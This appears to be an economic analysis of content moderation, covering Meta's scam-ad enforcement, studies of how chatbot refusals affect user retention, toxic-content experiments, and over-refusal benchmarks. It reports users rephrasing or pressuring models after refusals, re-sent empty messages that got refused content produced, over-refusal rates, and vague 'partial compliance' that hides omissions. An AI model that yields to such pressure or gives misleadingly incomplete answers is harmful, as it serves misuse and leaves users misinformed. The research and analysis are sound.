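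Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when.

Even a perfect classifier with a strict threshold would leave up scam ads that the rules don't forbid. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, including offers of fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

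### The revenue limit and the expected fines

According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. The manager in charge told staff that lost revenue from both scam ads and "benign" ads blocked by mistake counted toward this limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

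The allowance shows that Meta bore the cost of over-blocking advertisers directly, unlike the cost of over-blocking most ordinary posts. Lost revenue counted against the allowance equally whether it came from a scammer or an honest business. A team under such a limit has a strong reason to avoid mistakes, because each one uses up allowance that could have gone toward removing scammers, but it also has a reason to leave the biggest scammers alone, because removing them would use up the most.

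The $135 million limit on lost revenue is less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from scam ads with clear signs of fraud. The limit was probably looser than that suggests, because when Meta removes an ad, another advertiser takes the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. It could hardly have planned this if all the scam revenue it removed had counted against the 0.15% limit.

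Meta's staff regarded fines for scam ads as certain and expected them to be as high as $1 billion. A document from November 2024 put revenue from ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, and stated that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. At that rate, Meta would earn $1 billion in less than eight weeks. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone said this was not the company's policy.

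How a fine is calculated matters as much as its size. If Meta expects to pay about $1 billion whether it shows 10 billion or 15 billion scam ads a day, the fine gives it no reason to remove any particular ad. A much smaller penalty, charged for each ad, could have a larger effect.

### Priority for regulators, celebrities and brands

Taiwan imposed a penalty of that kind when it required platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply. In the Reuters story that Carrier Management republished, Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam ads had fallen by 96%. Taiwan had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system, so the drop can't all be attributed to verification. In Meta's own tests, verification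 immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%.

Meta's systems showed some of those ads to users in other countries instead, which recovered much of the lost revenue and, as Meta's staff noted, moved the harm there too. Measurements from Taiwan alone therefore overstate how much the rule helped.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (about $7.9 billion in 2024). They also calculated that Meta could owe up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. Liability in those places alone might therefore have made worldwide verification roughly break even. Without that liability, Meta adopted what its staff called a "reactive only" stance and accepted universal verification only where the law required it.

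Stone replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that advertisers it considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue.

In Japan, Meta identified the words officials used to search its public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams it found. Staff wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone said this was not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the method would leave up any scam that officials' search terms didn't match.

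In October 2024, executives presented Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulation soon. Two years earlier, Meta had rated scam ads a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands. One document explained that these scams could reduce revenue by upsetting public figures and advertisers. Stone said that Meta had since greatly expanded the staff working on scam advertising. An impersonated celebrity has more influence over Meta than a pensioner who loses her savings, so these priorities closely match the models' prediction that a firm will be stricter where the victim is well known and can hurt it.

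Weak liability made Meta's policy affordable but did not force Meta to choose it. Google has the same immunity under American law, yet it started verifying all advertisers in 2020 and has now verified more than 90% of them. In April 2025, an internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their work concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

### Advertising from China

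China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to the documents, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and a follow-up from Zuckerberg, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

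Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband. He said Zuckerberg had told the teams working on scams and other serious harms to "redouble efforts" everywhere, including China. He also said Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months. Meta had also dropped its aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere, which Stone said was part of an effort to focus on the most serious risks to users worldwide. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes the former Meta executive Rob Leathern, who said there were ways to lower the rates and suggested dropping the worst partners.

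The fall to 9% shows that Meta could detect many more of these ads than it had been removing. The rebound is harder to interpret because scammers adapt, and some of their ads might have returned even if the team had stayed. The documents don't show how many honest Chinese businesses lost their accounts during the crackdown, so the figures can't establish the best level of enforcement.

Meta gave its largest Chinese advertising agencies a protection similar to cross-check. When its filters flagged an ad from one of them, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention", but its staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

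In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. Protected accounts made up more than 75% of that spending. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts that had run $2.8 million of the ads, after checking that colleagues in charge of growth would not object. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

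### What a 95% threshold implies

If Meta's only options were to ban an advertiser or leave it alone, its revealed cost ratio would be 19, meaning that wrongly banning an honest advertiser would cost Meta 19 times as much as keeping a fraudster.

Meta could have such a ratio without caring much about honest advertisers. Suppose every advertiser pays it $1,000. Banning an honest one loses Meta that $1,000. Keeping a fraudster brings in $1,000 but damages Meta through legal risk and lost trust. If that damage comes to $1,053, keeping the fraudster costs Meta a net $53, about a nineteenth of the cost of the wrong ban. A firm would therefore choose a 95% threshold if fraudsters' payments covered nearly all the damage they caused it.

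Meta expected fines to be much smaller than its revenue from scams, so fines alone would give it no reason to ban any advertiser. It does ban advertisers, so it must also consider other losses, such as users or honest advertisers leaving, or simply object to fraud.

Penalty prices can greatly reduce the implied ratio. If they keep out 80% of fraudulent ads but only 20% of honest ones, a ban prevents only the remaining 20% of the fraud but costs honest advertisers the remaining 80% of their business. A 95% threshold then implies that a wrong ban costs Meta only 4.75 times as much as leaving a fraudster completely alone.

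This works only if the higher price deters fraudsters more than honest businesses. If it deterred both equally, the ratio would still be 19. In Hua and Spier's model, a higher price can even drive out honest firms first. Stone's account of the tests suggests that penalty prices reduced fraud, but it doesn't show how many honest advertisers they drove away.

The 95% may also not be a true probability. If Meta trained its classifier on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest advertisers, but only 10% of actual advertisers were fraudulent, a score of 95% would correspond to a fraud probability of about 68%. The implied ratio would then be about 2.

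| Assumption | Cost to Meta of a wrong ban, compared with leaving a fraudster alone |
|---|---|
| Accurate scores, no penalty prices | 19 times |
| Accurate scores, penalty prices that keep out 80% of fraud and 20% of honest ads | 4.75 times |
| Overstated scores, no penalty prices | about 2 times |
| Overstated scores and the same penalty prices | about half |

The last three rows use invented numbers, but they show how much the conclusion depends on facts Meta has not published. With both adjustments, the same 95% threshold would mean Meta treats keeping a fraudster as the worse mistake.

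A high threshold might still be good for society if it protects honest advertisers from serious losses. A small shop that finds all its customers on Instagram could go out of business after a wrongful ban. But most scammers must take more from their victims than they spend on ads, or they would stop advertising. For a ratio of 19 to be right for society, an honest business that spends $1,000 on ads would have to lose more than $19,000 from a ban. A few might lose that much, but many could advertise on Google or TikTok instead. Honest advertisers also gain when scammers leave. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), an announcement by a law firm working for the county, alleges that scam ads push up auction prices for legitimate small businesses.

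A 95% threshold is therefore probably much too lax if the scores are accurate and penalty prices do little to deter scammers, but it could be close to right if the scores are badly overstated. The stronger evidence that Meta was too lax comes from cases where it had little doubt, such as Beijing Tengze and the Chinese agencies it declined to punish. Concern for revenue can explain those decisions, while concern for honest advertisers can't easily do so, and Meta's staff gave revenue as their reason for sparing the agencies.

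### Lawsuits and regulators since the reports

American victims have had little success making Meta pay. Some argued that Meta's AI tools had helped write the scams, so Meta had done more than host them. Horwitz had tested these tools by submitting ads that promised a return of 10% a week. Meta's software suggested new versions, including one that offered "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined the suggestions, but Meta showed the original ads to more than 20,000 users.

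In March 2026, a federal judge accepted that Meta could lose its Section 230 immunity by providing such tools. The case, *Bouck v. Meta*, was about a fraudulent share scheme. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the argument that overcame Meta's immunity also led to the plaintiffs' defeat. If Meta had helped make the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 law bars such claims under state law, so the judge dismissed the case in June. In a companion case, he had already ruled that Section 230 protects Meta when it only amplifies a scammer's ad, and in July another judge blocked two similar suits.

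A case brought by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness scammers used, has got further. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that each side must now hand over evidence. It adds that American bank customers tricked into authorising a payment usually have little right to a refund, so they often bear the whole loss. For 2025, Americans reported losing $2.1 billion to scams that started on social media.

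Public authorities and consumer groups have also sued Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Santa Clara County, California, in May 2026. The county wants Meta to change its practices, repay victims and pay civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Meta replied that the Reuters report behind the suit "distorts our motives and ignores the full range of actions we take". In October, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a similar suit by that state.

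The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC. The federation's Ben Winters writes that Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing its terms of service and Section 230. In an appeal in another case, Meta argued that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

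The largest threat to Meta now comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

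If the Commission confirms its finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of turnover. That would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, twelve times the most that Meta's staff had expected it to pay. The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers, make suspected scams easier to report and exchange warnings with banks. These measures would give Meta better information about which advertisers are honest, so it could ban more scammers without wrongly banning more legitimate businesses.

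## Experiments and chat logs on what refusals and harmful content cost the firm

Meta's staff could estimate the cost of wrongly banning an advertiser from what that advertiser had been paying. A chatbot developer has no such figure when its model refuses a harmless question, and a social network has none when it leaves up an insult. Either firm may still lose money if users stop writing, switch to a rival or spend less time on the site, or if advertisers go elsewhere. Several researchers have measured these reactions without the companies' help.

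### A coin toss in the chat logs

Users whose requests a chatbot refuses often leave sooner than other users, but this is weak evidence that refusals drive them away. Most refused prompts are risky, and people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever reply they get. A firm could test the effect of refusals with a randomised trial, but it would have to answer some requests that its policy requires the model to refuse.

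Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon synopsis in which a character hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once, and chance decided which conversation got the answer.

Kireyev applied this idea to WildChat and to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a research website where visitors could choose among models. He used an AI model to judge whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal, then checked whether the user sent another message. The analysis covered only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had given at least a slight risk score. Because identical prompts are uncommon, Kireyev also used a statistical model to compare similar ones. The model used a prompt's wording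 and risk score to estimate how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue, and adjusted for both. For Koala-13b, an openly published model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue before the adjustment and 3 points less likely after it.

The study covered 15 models in 19 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. Thirteen pairings had enough data for a precise estimate.

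| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal on the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
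| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
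| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, extra risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 points. The other six rows show no clear effect, but not all of them rule out harm to the firm. GPT-4.1-mini's effect must be close to zero, while GPT-4o-mini's effect in the risky sample could be a drop of 11 points.

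The two rows for GPT-4o come from the same version of the model on the same website, but the loss was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the sample with extra risky prompts. The loss from a refusal therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the model, so a developer can't take the figure from someone else's results.

Users who keep chatting after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Across the 13 pairings, 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and it frequently produced what it had just refused to write. This persistence probably explains why refusals seemed to increase use of that model. The extra messages hardly benefit the developer, which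 pays for the computing each time.

### How far the chat logs can be trusted

Treating refusals as a coin toss works only if nothing else separates the refused users from the answered ones. Kireyev's adjustment might miss a sign in the prompt of a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the safety training, that affects both the model's response and the user's persistence. For four of the seven clear losses, such a hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain the result away, but the other three are less secure. The method also works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that too little random variation remained to measure their effect.

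The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, and the users were visitors to free research websites, many of them enthusiasts testing the models. Paying customers with work to finish might react differently. Kireyev also measured only whether the user sent one more message, which is weak evidence of whether a customer would cancel an account.

Refusals can clearly end some conversations early and still have little effect on total use. In the general WildChat sample of 14,848 conversations, GPT-4o refused the first request in 540 of the risky ones. Each refusal lowered the chance that the conversation would continue by 7.6 percentage points, so together they ended about 41 conversations that would otherwise have continued. That is 0.3% of the sample, which a manager who watched only total use would barely notice.

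The estimates also combine justified and mistaken refusals. The cutoff for a risky prompt was low enough to include many harmless requests, but the figures also include users who wanted something dangerous. A developer that counts every lost message as a drawback of strictness therefore has some reason to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Meta's revenue limit similarly covered lost income from both scammers and honest businesses.

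### How people judge refusals

Votes on Chatbot Arena show a stronger dislike of refusals. On this website, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal was compared with an ordinary answer, it won only 4% of the time. Both models had received the same prompt, so that result can't be due to refusals being more common on unpopular prompts.

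About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged. Those prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, though not every unflagged prompt is harmless. Refusals won 7% of their comparisons when the prompt was unflagged and 11% when it was flagged, so voters gave models only slightly more credit for refusing flagged prompts. A developer that trained its model on such votes without correcting for this would teach it to refuse less often overall, rather than to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

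The votes probably overstate how much refusals annoy people in everyday use. Someone who sees a refusal beside a full answer knows what the refusing model withheld, whereas most chatbot users see only one reply. Voting also has no consequences for the voter, and the visitors to such a site aren't typical customers.

The wording of a refusal also affects users' opinions. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people, who imagined making a request for either an innocent or a malicious reason and then rated a prepared reply. People liked flat refusals least, and liked refusals that gave a reason or offered related information somewhat more. The refusal they liked best was "partial compliance", a reply with general information but no usable details, which hurt their opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal. The imagined motive made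 little difference, and people preferred full answers even when they were playing someone malicious.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals. The nine models they tested seldom used partial compliance, and the scoring programs that developers use in training often ranked it last. But partial compliance, as they define it, is deliberately vague and does not indicate that anything has been left out. A nurse who asks about a toxin might think she had received a complete answer. She would be as badly off as after a flat refusal, or worse off if she acted on the vague answer, but the developer would receive fewer complaints.

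In the threshold rule, vague answers reduce the developer's share of the over-blocking loss (b) more than they reduce the loss itself (B). If they halved that share for the strict firm in the first example, its threshold would fall from about 1% to about 0.5%, even further below the best level of 5%.

An honest explanation also helps, though less. Longer ethical refusals won more votes in Pasch's data, and in Kireyev's logs the shorter refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo led to a 16.6-point drop, compared with 9.6 points for the longer ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment with refusals based on inability rather than safety. Explanations made people more satisfied with those refusals, but people still preferred invented answers to refusals in general. Refusals didn't noticeably lower satisfaction with the model's other answers, so an occasional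 one may do little damage to a product's reputation.

### Whether refused users switch to a rival

The number of users who cancel a subscription or move to a competitor after a refusal would be more informative. Developers could look for this in their own records, but outside researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence.

The closest study, *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model which chatbots people would choose. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. If every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain market share. These results fit the economic prediction that a strict firm loses users to permissive rivals. But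 the market shares come from a model fitted to votes on a free website, and the study did not track users from one product to another.

A few bad experiences may drive a customer away. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the customers who left long-term did so after a single failed exchange, and 90% after three or fewer. Those failures weren't necessarily refusals, and the figures don't show how many customers stayed after a failed exchange.

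The cost of a lost message depends on how the developer earns money. If users pay a flat monthly fee, a customer who gives up early saves the developer some computing costs, and the developer loses money only if the customer cancels. A developer that charges by use or shows advertisements loses some revenue at once.

### Toxic posts can increase use

Social networks face a different problem, because some harmful content keeps people on the site. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also silently hid posts and comments for six weeks if a classifier estimated that more than 30% of readers would find them toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

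People in that group spent 9% less time on Facebook. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The economists estimated the lost advertising revenue at $440 in total, or about 60 cents per participant. Since the extension must have hidden several hundred items per person, the average toxic item earned the platforms roughly a tenth of a cent. Even that small amount would give a platform that bore none of the harm a reason to leave such items up.

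Some of the lost time went to competitors, as participants spent 22% more time on related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social networks such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic posts when its rivals don't therefore loses some of its users' time to them, and a rule that applied to all platforms would probably cost each one less. The participants' own posts also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Their readers presumably benefited, but the platforms may also have earned less from those readers.

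The extra time doesn't show that users want toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, though they didn't ask for more to read a merely profane one. People may open the comments on a toxic post out of curiosity and later regret it.

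A newer experiment complicates the earlier findings. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect. The users who had toxic posts hidden also felt lonelier, perhaps because many of those posts came from people they knew or from their own political side.

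The economists value this loss at about $158 per person. If the platforms lost about 60 cents of revenue per user, as in the earlier experiment, they bore only about 0.4% of the cost of hiding the posts. This estimate of the internalised share is very rough, because the two figures come from different groups of people and the $158 depends on putting a price on symptoms. Not all the hidden posts were harmless, and one experiment isn't enough to establish such a surprising result. But even if the true loss were a tenth as large, the platforms would have borne only about 4% of it.

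### Removing attacks can increase use too

*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) found that moderation could be good for business. Its author, an economist who also worked on the NetzDG study, collected 6,000 hateful tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting a tweet raised the chance that Twitter removed it within three weeks by 1.4 percentage points, or 66%. The users who posted the reported tweets were no less active afterwards and posted no less hate. But the people they had replied to in those tweets spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or ten extra minutes a week.

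That effect looks too large for so few removals. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the reported accounts, which it might have punished in ways outsiders couldn't see, such as a temporary lock. If only the removals and these additional cases, together about 8% of reports, had any effect, the people attacked in those cases would have had to spend about two extra hours a week on Twitter, more than doubling their use. Unless Twitter imposed many more hidden penalties, the true effect is probably smaller than 10%.

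The two experiments are still compatible. The browser extension hid toxic posts from everyone in the group but punished no one, and most of those posts would have been aimed at other people. The reports could lead Twitter to act against someone who had just attacked the user. A platform might therefore earn most by removing attacks that drive their targets away while keeping the quarrels that onlookers enjoy. In Bocconi University's *Toxicity Threshold*, Jiménez-Durán suggests that it may be profitable to leave some toxic content up and let users see that the platform punishes some of it, but says future research would have to confirm this.

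Users misjudge how much a platform moderates, which makes it hard for them to reward it for moderating more. Jiménez-Durán also surveyed 3,000 American Twitter users, whose median guess was that Twitter punished 36% of hateful tweets. The actual rate was between 3.6% and 9.1%, depending on how strictly one defines hate. People told the higher figure wanted almost the same payment to give up social media for a week as people told the lower one, about $34 on average. A platform that doubled its removals would apparently gain little goodwill by announcing it.

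### Advertisers may pay less for a toxic site

Extra use is worth less to a platform if advertisers object to what users are looking at. The browser experiment measured how many advertisements people saw, with prices assumed to stay the same. Removing toxic posts cut advertisement views by 6% on Twitter, which could have kept its revenue if the removal had also raised the price of an advertisement by about 6.4%. Views fell by 27% on Facebook, which would have needed a price increase of about 37%.

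The best-known case of advertisers reacting to a change in moderation followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, when many said they worried about their brands appearing beside offensive posts. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average price of a thousand advertisement views on the site fell 61%, from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023. If toxic content caused even a fifth of that fall, it cost Twitter more than the extra views were worth.

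But the price recovered to $2.23 in 2024, and the economists infer that advertisers may not be very sensitive to toxicity. They also cite research showing that advertisers often don't know when their ads appear near misinformation. Prices alone are weak evidence either way. A platform that lost half of its advertisers could sell fewer ads at the old price, and the purchase changed much more about Twitter than the amount of offensive content.

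Advertisers that prefer to avoid a whole subject, such as war or sex, can also push a platform towards over-blocking, as the economic models predict. Companies that build products on an AI model may have a similar effect on its developer. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service would be embarrassed by an offensive answer but would hardly care if the chatbot refused to write a violent story.

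### What the figures imply about the firm's shares

Through lost use, a firm appears to bear only a small part of the cost of over-blocking. Suppose a continued conversation is worth one cent to a developer. A refusal that makes continuing 7.6 percentage points less likely then costs the developer less than a tenth of a cent, while the user may have lost an answer worth several dollars.

Cancellations could make refusals much more expensive for the developer. If one refusal in 1,000 led a subscriber to cancel a $20-a-month plan a year earlier than they otherwise would have, the average refusal would cost the developer 24 cents, about 300 times as much as the lost messages. The developer's share of the over-blocking loss therefore depends mainly on the cancellation rate, which outsiders don't know.

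Chat logs also miss most of the loss to users whom refusals don't drive away. Some, like the chemist who gets more from a chatbot than she pays for it, put up with the refusals. Others would have left anyway. When the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered users, only 36% to 41% of them sent another message, and many of the rest had presumably got what they came for. If the model had refused them, they would have lost their answer, but the log would still have shown a single exchange.

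Users' reactions to harmful content can give a firm reason to block it or to allow it. Someone who is attacked on a social network may use it less, so the platform bears part of the harm. Onlookers may use it more, so the platform earns money from the harm, before counting any losses from lawsuits, fines or departing advertisers. Similarly, a chatbot that complies with a dangerous request may keep a user who would have left after a refusal.

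These figures leave out harm to people who don't use the product. Jiménez-Durán concluded that Twitter's moderation could be about right for both its profits and society, but only if hate speech did little harm outside the platform. The later NetzDG study, which linked the law to fewer hate crimes, suggests that this outside harm can be considerable. The victims of those crimes may not have had accounts, so a platform that set its threshold by watching its users would have missed the harm to them.

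## Refusal rates of deployed AI models and the problem of judging excess

Users' reactions show part of what a wrong refusal costs a developer, but not how often models refuse wrongly. Outsiders can't see a company's traffic, so they send each model harmless prompts that look dangerous and count the refusals. They also need to send harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones alone.

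### How over-refusal tests work

XSTest, an early test, has 250 handwritten safe prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Newer models answer nearly all of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing to get harder prompts in larger numbers. An AI model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. The released benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones.

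They also made a "hard" set of about 1,000 prompts that were judged harmless but that at least three leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of these, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen for having been refused. Some of them may also deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could be harmful. Selecting prompts that several models refused would tend to concentrate these mistakes in the hard set.

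Another approach is to keep the task the same and change only the danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set has the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. If a model refuses only the most dangerous version, the wording of the task can't be the reason.

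Sometimes the right response depends on who is asking. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 biology prompts that a model should always answer and 398 that it should refuse for the general public, but they would let verified scientists have answers to 149 of the 398. Refusing one of those 149 would be correct for an anonymous user but over-blocking for a virologist with an approved laboratory.

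### Whether safer models have to refuse more

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both refusal rates ranked the models in the same order. Most developers seemed to be accepting over-refusal in exchange for safety. For example, the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts. A later version refused only 13% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

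In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (May 2026) audited 21 openly published models and reported almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful prompts. The correlation was −0.032, whereas a trade-off would make it strongly negative.

| Model | Refused harmless OR-Bench prompts | Gave harmful answers to harmful prompts |
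|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from Airavata, a small Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the audit's table is about −0.38. The rank correlation, which Cui and colleagues used, is about −0.32 even with Airavata included. Both figures suggest a trade-off, but a much weaker one than in the earlier study, and with so few models either could be due to chance.

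The studies also defined safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted only refusals of harmful prompts as safe, so a model that refuses more of everything automatically looks safer. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted harmless replies to those prompts, such as one that corrects a bigoted premise. However, the audit measured harm less reliably than over-refusal. Its two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harmful answers (0.36). Such noise would hide part of any real trade-off between the two.

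Neither correlation shows whether a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other, because both compare different models. If some models are much better than others at recognising harm, the two error rates can be unrelated across models even though each developer faces a strict trade-off with its own model. A better test is to make one model more cautious and measure how both error rates change. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts but only 10% more of the harmless ones. Both models answered fewer harmful prompts and refused more harmless ones, as the threshold rule predicts, but the ratio between the two changes differed greatly.

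Developers can avoid this trade-off by building a better model that makes fewer errors of both kinds. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that gave instructions to a robot health attendant and found the fewest violations among Claude, GPT-5 and the better Gemini models. Most of these refused no more harmless instructions than far less safe models did, although Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions, against an average of 11.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer needless refusals. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests on their own models, but the results fit the outside evidence.

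### Whether caution follows the firm's costs

If firms' own costs shape refusals, models from countries with different laws should treat the same text differently. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* by asking models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues every two weeks between July and September 2025. DeepSeek's Chinese model refused about 31% of the pages on topics that China censors, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Chinese law requires AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values", so DeepSeek risks punishment for text that OpenAI can produce without penalty.

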